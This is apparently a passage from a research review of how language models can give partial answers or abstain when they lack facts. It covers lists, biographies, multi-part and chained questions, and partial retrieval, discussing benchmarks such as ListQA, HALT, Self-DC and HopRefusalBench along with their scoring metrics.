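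UAlign involves more than relabelling. After sampling the ten answers, Xue and colleagues train two copies of the main model to predict, from the question alone, how often the main model will be right and how much its answers will vary. A reward model uses both predictions to judge whether an answer is correct, and the researchers then use that reward to train the main model with reinforcement learning.

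On three sets of short questions, Llama-3-8B either answered correctly or rightly refused 43.7% of the time after this training, compared with 38.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. The method was designed for such questions, and it checks each answer by testing whether the answer contains the reference or the reference contains the answer. This works for a birthplace but not for a biography, because no single phrase has to appear in every correct biography.

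### Lost content or more errors?

The fall in F1 does not by itself show that abstention training caused more errors. VeriScore gives an answer with no supported claims an F1 of zero, so a model that refused every request would score zero without making any false statements. In the ten-fact example, the full biography has a higher F1 than the four safest facts, even though it has 3.5 expected errors compared with their 0.2.

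The drop in precision on Qwen3-8B's biographies, from 30.7 to 18.7, is harder to interpret. A smaller share of the model's statements may have been correct, or refusals may have been scored as zero. A refusal contains no claims and so has no precision, but a program that averages over all requests has to assign it some value, and a zero would lower the average even if the model's statements were no less accurate.

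To estimate roughly how large this effect could be, suppose refusals scored zero and the biographies that Qwen3-8B still wrote were as complete as before. Recall fell to 45% of its earlier value, so the model would have answered about 45% of the requests. Its precision on those would be 18.7/0.45, or about 42, compared with 30.7 originally, so the remaining biographies would have been more accurate than before.

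The same averages could come from a model that seldom refused and wrote shorter, less accurate biographies. The refusal rate would help show which happened, but Luo and colleagues don't report it. They do report that recall on biographies fell by 31% to 89%, depending on the model, which is a large loss of correct content.

Whether this loss outweighs the avoided errors depends on the scoring. Before abstention training, about 31% of the claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies were supported. If unsupported claims count as wrong, each claim scores on average about 5 × 0.31 − 3 ≈ −1.5 points under the +2/−3 scoring, so a model that refused every biography would do better than one that wrote them all in full. Full biographies score better than refusals only if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.44 times the reward for a correct fact. F1 has no such penalty, so it can't show that abstaining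 was the wrong choice for a reader who minds errors.

### A mixed result on Wikipedia biographies

Franzmeyer and colleagues (2025) report a less one-sided comparison in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*. Their method trains models to leave out the facts they would get wrong. One of their baselines, IDK, follows the published code of Cheng and colleagues and trains a model to either answer a request completely or abstain entirely. The biographies cover a random sample of people on Wikipedia, many of them little known.

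Recall was measured against the number of facts in the reference biography and, separately, against the number that the original model got right when given four example biographies. The second measure doesn't penalise a model for leaving out facts the original model couldn't produce.

| Model | Correct facts before fine-tuning | F1 against reference: ordinary → IDK | F1 against model's own knowledge: ordinary → IDK |
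|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13% | 0.23 → 0.14 | 0.26 → 0.25 |
| Llama-3-70B | 31% | 0.26 → 0.28 | 0.35 → 0.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 6% | 0.14 → 0.11 | 0.20 → 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6% | 0.15 → 0.13 | 0.21 → 0.19 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, IDK training lowered F1 for the three smaller models and raised it for Llama-3-70B. That gain is only 0.02 when measured against the reference biography, with a reported spread of 0.01 on each figure, but it is larger when measured against the model's own knowledge. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested the same four models on mathematics, medical questions and coding. IDK training lowered F1 against the full answer in all twelve of those cases, so Llama-3-70B on biographies was the only one of the sixteen cases in which it rose.

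One possible explanation is that the largest model knows some people well and others hardly at all, so complete answers and complete refusals would suit it better. The results can't confirm this, partly because Franzmeyer and colleagues don't state how they decided whether a model could answer a biography request. Cheng and colleagues check whether a response contains a short reference answer. A developer could adapt this test to biographies by requiring all, most or just one of the facts to be correct, and each choice would produce a different set of refusals.

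Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B wrote about ten facts per biography and got roughly three right. Under the +2/−3 scoring, the average biography scores about −14 points, so a refusal is much better than the full text. The three correct facts alone would score 6.

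## List questions: missing items, wrong items and knowing when to stop

A biography has no agreed length, but some questions, such as "Which buildings did the architect design?", have a definite set of correct answers. To answer this one well, a model needs to know whether the architect designed each building it names, which of her buildings it has left out, and whether the list is complete.

A model can know that some items belong on a list without knowing how many there are or whether it has named them all. Suppose it is asked which buildings an architect designed and is 95% sure of each of five. If errors are independent, there is a 77% chance that she designed all five, but that figure gives no information about whether she designed a sixth. The model might know that she designed eight buildings but be able to name only five, or it might name all eight without knowing that the list is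 complete.

### Five buildings out of eight

Suppose the architect designed eight buildings and the model knows five of them. F1 is again 2S/(|A| + N), but N is now the true number of buildings instead of a typical number of claims.

| Answer | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| The five known buildings | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
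| Five plus three guesses, none right | 5 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Five plus three guesses, one right | 6 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Five plus three guesses, two right | 7 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Five plus three guesses, all right | 8 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If each of the three guesses has a 40% chance of being right, the longer list has an expected F1 of 0.775, slightly above the 0.769 for the five known buildings alone, but it contains 1.8 wrong buildings on average. Under the +2/−3 scoring, where a fact is worth stating only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right, the guesses would lower the expected total from 10 points to 7.

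As with biographies, adding an item raises the expected F1 if its probability p of being correct is more than half the current F1. This is because 2(S + p)/(|A| + N + 1) is greater than 2S/(|A| + N) exactly when p > S/(|A| + N). For the five known buildings, the threshold is 5/13, or about 0.38.

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves a general version for classifiers that accurately estimate how likely each label is to be correct. To maximize F1, a classifier should include every item whose chance of being correct is at least half the highest F1 it can achieve. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5. A developer therefore can't use F1 alone to train a model to list only items that are at least 60% likely to be correct.

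The threshold also depends on the other candidates. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a 10% chance of being correct is worth including if it is the most likely candidate, but not if there are many candidates with a 50% chance each, because the threshold is then about one third.

When a model can't tell the candidates apart at all, the best policy under F1 is to include all of them. Suppose it can produce the names of 100 buildings from the right country and period, eight of which are the architect's, but can't distinguish those eight from the rest. Listing ten at random gives an expected F1 of about 0.09, and listing all 100 gives 0.15. Lipton and colleagues call such behaviour undesirable in their case study, which assigns subject labels to medical articles. A model trained only to maximise F1 could learn to do the same.

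### Testing models on lists

*QAMPARI* (2022) was an early test of list questions. Each question has at least five answers, and the average is 13. Both closed-book models and models that read retrieved passages struggled with it. *RoMQA* (2023) also asks for several answers per question. According to *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), both benchmarks check only how far the model's set of answers overlaps with the correct set. The *ListQA* benchmark also tests whether the model organises the answers as requested.

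Human annotators wrote ListQA's 9,045 questions from Wikipedia tables. The simple questions ask only for names, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a certain choreography award. The complex ones also ask for details about each item, such as who received an award and whether they won. The prompt tells models to give 3 to 10 items. The reference answers contain 3 to 8, averaging 4.67.

Scoring a list requires deciding which item in the answer corresponds to which item in the reference. ListQA does this in four steps:

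1. A program splits the model's answer and the reference answer into items.
2. It measures the word overlap between every listed item and every reference item, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total overlap.
3. A language model judges whether each pair matches in meaning. Listed items without a partner count as wrong.
4. The program computes precision, recall and F1 from the pairs judged correct.

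Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran judge pairs separately because a model given a whole list tends to accept it if most of the items look plausible. Their scores correlate strongly with human graders' scores (r = 0.965).

One question is which films won a South African award between 2017 and 2022. The example answer lists three of the four winners, omits *Kanarie* and includes *Wonderlus*, which was nominated but didn't win, so its F1 is 0.75. On another question, about Dua Lipa's nominations for the choreography award, a model gives two of the four correct items and no wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.67.

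ListQA also scores format separately, and any list with fewer than three items gets zero for format. The Dua Lipa answer therefore fails on format even though both items are correct and properly laid out. An invented third item would have lowered its F1 to 0.57 but raised its format score to full marks. The benchmark also gives no credit for abstaining, as Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran acknowledge. A refusal gets an F1 of zero, the same as a list of invented items.

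They tested 34 models. In the table, "thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The last column shows scores when the prompt included the Wikipedia page the question was based on. All scores are F1 out of 100.

| Model | Closed-book, no thinking | Closed-book, thinking | Source page supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | mode not available | 60.7 | not tested |
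| GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 37.9 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 36.2 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 18.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3 | not tested | 37.6 |

GPT-5.4 had the best score without thinking, 36.5. Thinking raised the scores of the eight models tested both ways by 3 to 9 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 56.4, did much better than all the others. Neither has a mode without thinking, so we can't tell from the results how much of their lead comes from thinking rather than greater knowledge. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested both in April 2026, and newer models may well score higher.

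Supplying the source page raised scores by 34 to 65 points for the nine models tested that way. Most closed-book errors therefore came from failing to produce the facts, since the same models could usually assemble a list when given the page. The experiment can't separate facts a model never learned from facts it had stored but failed to recall.

The models also added many wrong items. Without thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 had 40% recall and 46% precision on a simpler measure based on text matching. A model that stopped at what it knew would have much higher precision than recall. Text matching misses some correct answers that are worded differently, so the true precision is probably higher. The instruction to give at least three items also discourages short lists, although 12% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers had fewer than three.

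Omissions were the larger problem on a test with a different format. *SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about human genes, some with several correct options. On the questions with several correct options, precision was almost always higher than recall, so models tended to choose only some of the correct options. Multiple-choice questions supply the candidates, so a model doesn't have to produce plausible names to fill out a list. How often models omit or invent items seems to depend partly on the test's format.

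### Deciding when to stop

A model writes a list one item at a time and has to end it at some point. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, write the probability of producing a particular list of k items as

p(⟨e₁, …, eₖ⟩ | question) = p(stop | question, e₁, …, eₖ) × ∏ p(eᵢ | question, e₁, …, eᵢ₋₁)

The probability that a model writes a particular list is the product of its chances of writing each item after the ones before it, multiplied by its chance of stopping after the last one. When the model stops, it has not written out the candidates it is omitting, so it can't compare them with the items on the list.

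Even a small chance of stopping after each item makes a complete list much less likely. If the model knows all eight buildings but has a 10% chance of stopping after each of the first seven, it will complete the list only 48% of the time (0.9⁷).

Judging is simpler than listing, because the model sees one candidate and answers yes or no. To compare the two tasks without testing factual knowledge, Chen and colleagues gave models 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models had to list every word that fits the rule in one version and judge each word separately in the other. A program computed the correct answers.

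Judging was more accurate than listing for every model. As the Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing and from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging. When Chen and colleagues asked three of these models to write the rule as a short program, the programs selected the right words with an F1 of at least 0.98. The models evidently understood the rule but had trouble listing the words that fit it.

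Stopping was only part of this difficulty. In another version, the model filled in a yes-or-no box for every word, so it didn't have to copy out the chosen words or decide when to stop. This raised the 14-billion-parameter model's F1 from 0.40 to 0.53, still well below the 0.76 it achieved by judging words one at a time.

Some models stopped too late rather than too early. The correct lists averaged 4.9 words, but a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 5.5 to 6.8 depending on the prompt, and the same model before instruction training averaged 8.5. At that size, the problem was often choosing the wrong words.

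Reasoning nearly removed the difference between listing and judging on this task. When GPT-5.1 could reason first, its F1 for listing rose from 0.67 to 0.98, the same as its F1 for judging. Claude Opus 4.8's F1 for listing rose from 0.88 to 0.96, compared with nearly 1.00 for judging. A model that reasons first can apply the rule to each word in turn before writing the list.

This works because there is a compact rule and a visible set of candidates. Reasoning helped less reliably when models wrote tests for computer programs from a description, with no ready-made rule to apply. It helped Claude Opus 4.8 considerably but not GPT-5.1. A question about the architect's buildings also lacks such a rule, because the model has to recall the candidates before it can check them. That may be why thinking brought only modest gains on ListQA.

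### Why missing items survive review

A model could review and correct its own list or another model's. It can check the items already listed, but it has to think of a missing item before it can check it. Chen and colleagues point out that even a reviewer that judged every candidate perfectly couldn't confirm that a list was complete without checking every possible candidate or having other evidence, such as the total number of members.

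They tested this by adding two wrong words to some correct lists of synonyms, removing two correct words from others, and asking models to repair the lists. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model caught 71% of the added words but restored only 10% of the removed ones. The 14-billion-parameter model caught 86% and restored 15%. The 72-billion-parameter model restored 38%, but also added an average of more than five unsupported words to each list that needed no correction.

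This habit of adding words makes raw detection rates misleading. On the word lists with a fixed rule, GPT-5.1 found 94% of added errors and 64% of omissions, but it also removed words from 64% of the correct lists and added words to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for added errors and 9 for omissions, and the second figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

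A review that only removes items can raise precision but not recall. In a deployed system where a language model wrote answer keys, Chen and colleagues found that omissions outnumbered wrong inclusions by ten to one across 43,227 scored items. The keys had already gone through review, which probably contributed to the imbalance. The same could happen to training data if developers clean a model's lists by deleting whatever a checker rejects. The lists would become more accurate but remain incomplete, and a model trained on them might learn to present such lists as complete.

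### Items the model knows but leaves out

A model may know an item that it leaves out of a list. In *The Canonical Order Problem*, Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) studied 37 sets with well-defined members, such as the planets and the popes. Each set has a conventional, or canonical, order, such as alphabetical for German states and chronological for US presidents. They asked models for the whole set but controlled how the list began. The table gives F1 out of 100 for two Gemma 3 models on sets with more than 50 members.

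| Start of the list | 12 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing supplied | 80.9 | 85.1 |
| First item in the usual order | 82.6 | 83.4 |
| One random item | 72.8 | 81.6 |
| Several shuffled items | 48.2 | 57.5 |

Supplying the first item had mixed effects, but supplying several shuffled items lowered F1 for all four model sizes tested and for small, medium and large sets. For instance, when the 12-billion-parameter model had to continue a list that began with nine of Germany's 16 states in random order, it tended to omit Bremen.

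Schrader and colleagues also examined the model's internal predictions and suggest that it first retrieves the members of the set, then sorts them into the usual order and selects the next one. In a list of Formula 1 world champions, the model left out three drivers who had ranked high among the candidates for the next item, especially early in the list, because none of them ever ranked first. This is a single example, but it shows how a model can leave out a name that it was close to producing.

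These results suggest that a developer who asks for the architect's buildings once, and counts any missing ones as unknown, will mislabel some that the model knows. Asking several times and from different starting points would find more of them. The order of items in training targets may matter too, since shuffling a list could make it harder for the model to produce the remaining items.

### Checking items separately

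*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method for removing wrong items and tests it on lists and biographies. In Chain-of-Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers those questions and then revises the draft. In the versions that worked best on lists, the model couldn't see the draft while it answered the questions, which kept it from repeating its mistakes.

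One set of 56 questions asked for people in a given profession who were born in a given city. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but correctly gave her birthplace as Chicago when asked about it separately. The main experiments used Llama 65B. Only about 17% of the people it listed fit the question, although it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly.

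The best version of the method raised precision on this set from 0.17 to 0.36. The average number of wrong names per answer fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the average number of correct names fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. Under the +2/−3 scoring, the average answer improved from about −7.7 points to −1.3, which is still worse than a refusal. Each question had around 600 correct answers, so the lists were very far from complete.

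Checking can improve recall by replacing a wrong answer with a right one. On questions with a few short answers, such as who invented the printing press and when, Dhuliawala and colleagues found that precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46.

Chen and colleagues tried to improve recall by starting with more candidates. They sampled ten lists from a model, pooled the items and had the same model judge each one. The pooled lists contained at most 55% of the correct members on average, and the model often failed to reject its own wrong suggestions. The final lists had a lower F1 than a single ordinary list for three of the four models, and about the same for the fourth.

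### What a label for a list would have to record

A question-level label can't describe the architect's list, because the model can name five of the eight buildings. A finer label would need a mark for each item and another for whether the list is complete.

| Part of the answer | What the label records | What the training target does |
|---|---|---|
| Five buildings the model names reliably | Correct and known | Lists them |
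| Three buildings it doesn't name reliably | Correct but not known | Leaves them out |
| Other buildings it sometimes suggests | Incorrect | Leaves them out |
| Completeness | The model's list lacks three buildings | States that the list is incomplete |

The item marks could come from comparing repeated attempts with a reference list. Questions about individual buildings could reveal knowledge that those attempts miss, but their wording matters. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that open questions worked better for checking than yes-or-no questions. They noticed that in some examples the model tended to agree with whatever the question proposed.

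The completeness mark needs its own test because it depends on what the model knows about the whole set. If the model reliably knows there are eight buildings, the target can present the list as five of eight. If the model doesn't know the total, the target should note only that there may be others. A model that can name all eight and knows there are no more can give the list without a warning.

An empty list needs the same distinction. "She never completed a building" means that the complete list has no members, while "I don't know of any" allows that she may have completed some. For some questions from Huang and colleagues, the correct response is "no right answer" because the databases record no value for the gene in question. A developer who trained a model on such questions would have to decide whether a gap in a database means that no answer exists or only that nobody has recorded one.

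Completeness marks also require complete reference lists. ListQA takes each reference from a single Wikipedia table, so a correct item missing from the table would count as wrong. This risk is lower for a closed set such as the German states than for the works of an obscure architect.

F1 can't measure whether a model has learned to use the completeness mark. The five correct buildings score 0.77 whether the model presents them as the architect's complete works or adds that there are three more it can't name. A user compiling a catalogue might stop searching after the first answer, but would know to keep looking after the second.

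## Requests with several parts or several entities

All the items on a list answer the same question, but other requests combine different questions. How those questions depend on one another determines how much a model can still answer when it lacks one of the facts.

| Structure | Request | What the model lacks | Correct partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent parts | What are the tuition fees and living costs for this degree, and may I work part-time? | The work rules | Gives both costs and says it doesn't know the work rules |
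| Comparison | Which of these two architects was born first? | One birth year | Gives the other birth year and says it can't compare them |
| Chain | In which city was the architect's teacher born? | The teacher's name | Says it doesn't know who taught her |

When the parts of a request are independent, leaving one unanswered doesn't make the other answers less useful. If the model is sure of both costs but would be guessing about the work rules, the best reply gives the costs and says that the model is unsure of the work rules. *Compound-QA* (2024), a benchmark of requests with several sub-questions, describes models that overlook some of them, so if a reply skipped the work rules, the reader couldn't tell whether the model didn't know the answer or missed the question.

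A comparison requires information about both entities, but rough knowledge of one may be enough. If one architect was born in 1931 and the other finished a building in 1925, the model can tell who is older without knowing the second architect's birth year.

In a chained request, each step needs the answer to the step before. To say where an architect's teacher was born, for example, a model must first know who taught her. It may know the birthplace of every architect who could have taught her, but this doesn't help if it can't tell which of them did. A model that doesn't know the first answer therefore usually can't answer the rest. If it knows the first answer but not the second, it can still name the teacher and say that it doesn't know where he was born.

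Let q₁ be the chance that the model names the right teacher, q₂ the chance that it then gives the right city, and g the chance that a wrong teacher happens to lead to the right city. The final answer is right with probability

P = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)g

With q₁ = 0.2, q₂ = 0.95 and g = 0.1, P is 0.27, far below the 0.6 needed to justify answering under the +2/−3 scoring. But if the question is whether her teacher was Portuguese, and 90% of the wrong candidates were Portuguese, P rises to 0.91. The model can then answer the question without knowing the first link, though it still shouldn't name a teacher.

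Small doubts also add up when each step of an answer depends on the one before. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of being right, and a wrong step can't lead to the right answer by luck, the final answer is right only 59% of the time. That is just below the threshold, even though each step would pass on its own. Some training methods cut off a chain of reasoning at its first error because of this dependence.

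Scoring each claim separately can hide errors that make later claims useless. If a user asks where someone's teacher was born, and the model names the wrong teacher but gives that man's birthplace correctly, one of its two claims is true. Its precision is 0.5, but nothing in the reply is useful to the user. When one claim depends on another, claim-level labels have to record that dependence.

### Grading each part separately

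Mohammadi ran a small pilot in November 2026 on questions with independent parts. In each of its 30 cases, a model receives some reference material and a three-part question. The cases come from five scenarios about UK immigration, international education and software tools. One question covers tuition, living costs and part-time work.

Each scenario appears with six versions of the material. Three versions cover a single part each, one covers parts one and two, one covers parts one and three, and one covers all three. Across all 30 cases, the material covers 50 parts and omits 40. Mohammadi also tried to include a tempting but unsupported inference in the partial versions. For example, one version states that a visa applicant must pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same healthcare rights as the applicant. It doesn't state what the surcharge buys, but a reader could easily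 conclude that healthcare is then free for all of them.

A judge model gives each part one of six verdicts:

- **Correct answer:** the reply answers a covered part from the material alone.
- **Answer plus claim:** the reply answers a covered part but adds something unsupported.
- **Correct withholding:** the reply makes no claim about an uncovered part.
- **Unsupported claim:** the reply makes a claim about an uncovered part.
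- **Unnecessary withholding:** the reply doesn't answer a covered part.
- **Refusal:** the model declines on safety or policy grounds.

The test measures whether the model stays within the material, so a claim that isn't in the material counts against the reply even if it is true. Skipping a part the material doesn't cover is as acceptable as saying "I don't know", so the test doesn't distinguish a model that reports a gap from one that ignores it.

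Mohammadi tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, sampling five replies per case. The default prompt only supplied the material. The other prompt also included an instruction to answer only from the material and to say when the material didn't cover part of the request. Claude Haiku 4.5 also served as the judge.

| Measure | Claude Haiku 4.5: default → instructed | Llama 3.1 8B: default → instructed |
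|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 0.71 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.06 |
| Covered parts with an added claim | 0.25 → 0.02 | 0.26 → 0.08 |
| Covered parts withheld | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.07 |
| All parts handled correctly | 0.54 → 0.99 | 0.44 → 0.87 |

These rates exclude refusals, which made up 12% of the parts in Llama's default run and at most 2% in the other three runs. One instruction on how to use the material removed nearly all the unsupported claims about uncovered parts, so the default figures mostly reflect how the models behave without such guidance. With the instruction, however, Llama withheld 7% of the parts it could have answered.

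Most of the remaining errors were answers that were more definite than the material supported. According to the material, "many" job sites prohibit bots, but a model answered with a flat "no". Most programmes required an English score of 6.5, but a model gave 6.5 as the required score. Both answers concern parts of the request that the material covers, so a test that only checked for answers to uncovered parts would miss these errors.

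### A result that depended on the judge

Mohammadi then had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, grade the same replies.

| Replies graded | Parts handled correctly: Haiku → Sonnet as judge | Covered parts with an added claim: Haiku → Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, default | 0.54 → 0.30 | 0.25 → 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, default | 0.44 → 0.32 | 0.26 → 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed | 0.99 → 0.90 | 0.02 → 0.17 |
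| Llama 3.1 8B, instructed | 0.87 → 0.81 | 0.08 → 0.19 |

Under the Haiku judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 handled 10 percentage points more parts correctly than Llama in the default condition, with a 95% interval of 1 to 19 points. Under the Sonnet judge, it scored 2 points lower than Llama, with an interval from 11 points lower to 8 points higher, so the two models were not distinguishable. The Haiku judge may have favoured its own model's replies, but it was also more lenient than the Sonnet judge towards Llama's, and the data can't separate favouritism from general leniency. The instruction had a large effect under both judges.

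Before the rubric had a verdict for added claims, Mohammadi's blind hand labels matched the judge's on 28 of 30 parts. After he added that verdict, they matched on 18 of 30. In a final round with clearer rules, he agreed with the Haiku judge on 20 parts and the Sonnet judge on 22. He and the judges could easily tell whether a reply had answered a part, but they often disagreed about whether it had strengthened the material.

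He also tried RAGAS faithfulness, a standard measure of how much of a reply is supported by its source. All 20 replies he tested scored below the maximum, including five in which he had found no unsupported claims. One reason is that the measure counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. Using this score as a training reward would therefore penalise correct abstention.

The pilot is small, and one person wrote the cases, the rubric and the hand labels. It also tests only answers based on supplied documents. A model can check whether a supplied page mentions work rules, but it has no page to check when it answers closed-book, so an instruction that works here may help much less with gaps in what a model has learned.

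### When partial context counts as insufficient

Under the "sufficient context" label of Joren and colleagues, only the five of Mohammadi's cases with full coverage would count as sufficient. The other 25 would count as insufficient, but they contain 35 of the 50 covered parts. A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would therefore withhold 70% of the answers it could have given.

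Joren and colleagues don't recommend such a rule, because models often answer correctly from insufficient context. One of their questions asks which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The supplied text lists the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, though a model that remembers the sitcom can supply the role. Joren and colleagues combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when to abstain, which raised accuracy on answered questions by 2 to 10%. They leave a graded sufficiency score to future work.

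Training on the two-way label worked poorly. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples from MuSiQue, a set of chained questions with supplied passages. In one version, they changed the answer to "I don't know" in 400 examples that had insufficient context.

| Mistral 7B on MuSiQue | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Fine-tuned on true answers | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
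| Fine-tuned with 20% "I don't know" | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

The model trained with refusals abstained less than the original and made more errors, perhaps partly because its training data mixed refusals with full answers. In the MuSiQue test sample, 55% of the questions had insufficient context. If the training data was similar, about 35% of the training examples still paired insufficient context with a full answer, which would have taught the model to answer anyway. Training was also unstable, so the exact results are not very reliable.

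Partial context is common in practice. *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that retrieve documents before answering, separates failed, partial and complete retrieval. On one dataset, up to 56% of searches found some but not all of the relevant documents. On HotpotQA, another set of chained questions, models abstained less and answered correctly more often as retrieval improved. But the study counts each reply as either an answer or an abstention, so the results don't show whether models with only some of the documents gave partial answers.

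Access rules can create the same problem. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) tests systems that are allowed to read only some of the documents needed for a full answer. It counts a partial answer as safe if it clearly states its limits and unsafe if it is presented as complete. Rewarding only abstention would miss this difference, and rewarding only answer quality would encourage overclaiming.

### Looking up only the missing part

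A system with a search tool can look up a missing fact instead of abstaining. *Self-DC* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) studies questions that combine known and unknown sub-questions. It calls a question "compositional unknown" if at least one of its sub-questions is unknown. A system that sorts whole questions into known and unknown would run a search for every such question, often with a long query that returns irrelevant pages.

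The CuQA dataset has about 550 questions built from events after a cutoff date. A language model writes one question about a recent event and another about an older fact, then merges them. Human annotators remove faulty questions and make the wording more natural. The model sometimes writes the two questions independently. For example, "Which countries signed a trilateral pact on 18 August 2023?" and "Which countries are in the G7?" become a question about which two G7 members signed the pact. In other cases, the second question depends on the first, as in "Did the first AI Safety Summit take place in an African country?"

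The Self-DC method uses the model's confidence c in its answer, together with two settings, α and β:

1. If c is below α − β, search for the question and answer from the results.
2. If c is above α + β, have the model write a background passage from memory and answer from that.
3. If c lies in between, split the question into sub-questions, apply the same procedure to each, and combine the answers.

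The method stops splitting and searches instead when it reaches a set depth or when a question yields only one sub-question. For GPT-4o mini on CuQA, α was 0.6 and β was 0.1, so the method split questions when the model's confidence was between 0.5 and 0.7.

GPT-4o mini answered 46.4% of CuQA's 500 test questions correctly without searching, and 55.4% when it searched for every question. Self-DC reached 56.4% with 468 searches when it estimated the model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and 53.8% with 78 searches when the model stated its own confidence. A method that searched repeatedly while reasoning reached 64.6%.

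With 78 searches, at least 422 questions received none, although each supposedly contained something the model couldn't know. The "unknown" label probably overstates the gaps, because Wang and colleagues define it by date and don't test what each model can answer. GPT-4o mini may have learned about some of the events in training. Some questions are also easy to guess. A model that has never heard of the AI Safety Summit could reasonably say that it probably didn't take place in Africa.

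CuQA scores one final answer per question, so it can't show whether a model without search would list the G7 members but say that it doesn't know who signed the pact. Splitting a question into sub-questions also introduces errors. Of the failures Wang and colleagues examined, 40% involved repeated sub-questions, and 13% involved irrelevant or incorrect ones.

### Using the steps of a chain to detect errors

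Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested chains closed-book. They gave nine models 1,433 questions from six datasets, along with a checked list of the steps needed to answer each one. For "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?", the steps are to list the founding members, name their capitals and find the northernmost. The models answered in three ways:

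- **Direct:** the model answers the original question.
- **Assistive:** the model sees all the steps and answers them in one reply.
- **Incremental:** the model answers each step in a separate prompt, which includes any earlier answers it needs but not the original question.

The steps add no facts, so they can help only if the model already has the knowledge. Smaller models often gained from them. On the Bamboogle dataset, Qwen2.5-72B rose from 31.7% correct to 58.5% when the prompt included all the steps. The strongest models gained little, and GPT-5.1 fell from 53.9% to 46.1% on MuSiQue when it answered one step at a time.

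Madhwal and colleagues got a more useful result by having the model abstain whenever its direct answer differed from the one it reached through the steps. For Llama 3.3 70B on Bamboogle, this caught 90% of the wrong direct answers, compared with 37% when they asked the model if it was sure. The reported scores imply that, in every 100 questions, the method would flag about 49 of the 55 wrong answers and wrongly withhold three or four correct ones.

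Some of the other scores are less impressive than they look. The main measure is an F1 for detecting wrong answers, which is high for any method that abstains often on a weak model. Qwen3-8B answered 88% of one dataset's questions wrongly, so abstaining on every question would score 0.94. The disagreement method scored 0.93 or 0.94. On the same dataset, it scored 0.73 to 0.74 on a second measure, for which blanket abstention scores 0.50, so it distinguished right answers from wrong ones only moderately well.

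The method also misses errors that a model repeats. On CRAG, one of the harder datasets, GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer both ways, and asking the model if it was sure worked better. Combining the two checks worked best. The disagreement check uses nearly six times as many tokens as a direct answer. The main experiments also relied on steps that people had verified.

When the answers differ, the model abstains on the whole question, even if it got the first two steps right. Disagreement alone doesn't show which step failed, but the incremental version already answers every step, so a developer could test each answer and keep the reliable ones.

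Madhwal and colleagues also found cases in which the model's direct answer was right but it couldn't supply the intermediate facts. They suggest the model had taken a shortcut. For instance, it may have read a sentence that gave the birthplace of the architect's teacher without giving the teacher's name. A developer who labels a chain by its first unknown fact would replace that correct answer with an abstention, so the final answer needs to be tested separately.

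### Chains that nobody can complete

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HopRefusalBench*, tested whether models stop when one step of a multi-step question has no answer. Their 889 questions have two to five steps. The step has no answer because nobody knows the fact, the question assumes something false, or the question leaves out a needed detail. They tested ten models, with and without a search tool that allowed up to eight searches. A reply passed only if it identified the actual problem. The table shows how often two models passed with search.

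| Position of the broken link | Example | Qwen3.5-397B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | How do people value the asset at the centre of the next economic bubble to burst? | 29.6% | 16.7% |
| Middle | What is the official language of the country hosting the 2050 edition of the competition that Eritrea first entered in Sydney? | 31.2% | 7.8% |
| End | Which country will host the 2050 edition of the competition that Cuba first entered in 1900? | 55.4% | 38.5% |

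Qwen3.5-397B had the best overall score, 42.9%. All ten models did best when the broken link came last. When it comes earlier, the rest of the question contains details that seem to imply an answer exists, and models often follow them. Every model also passed less often on five-step chains than on two-step chains.

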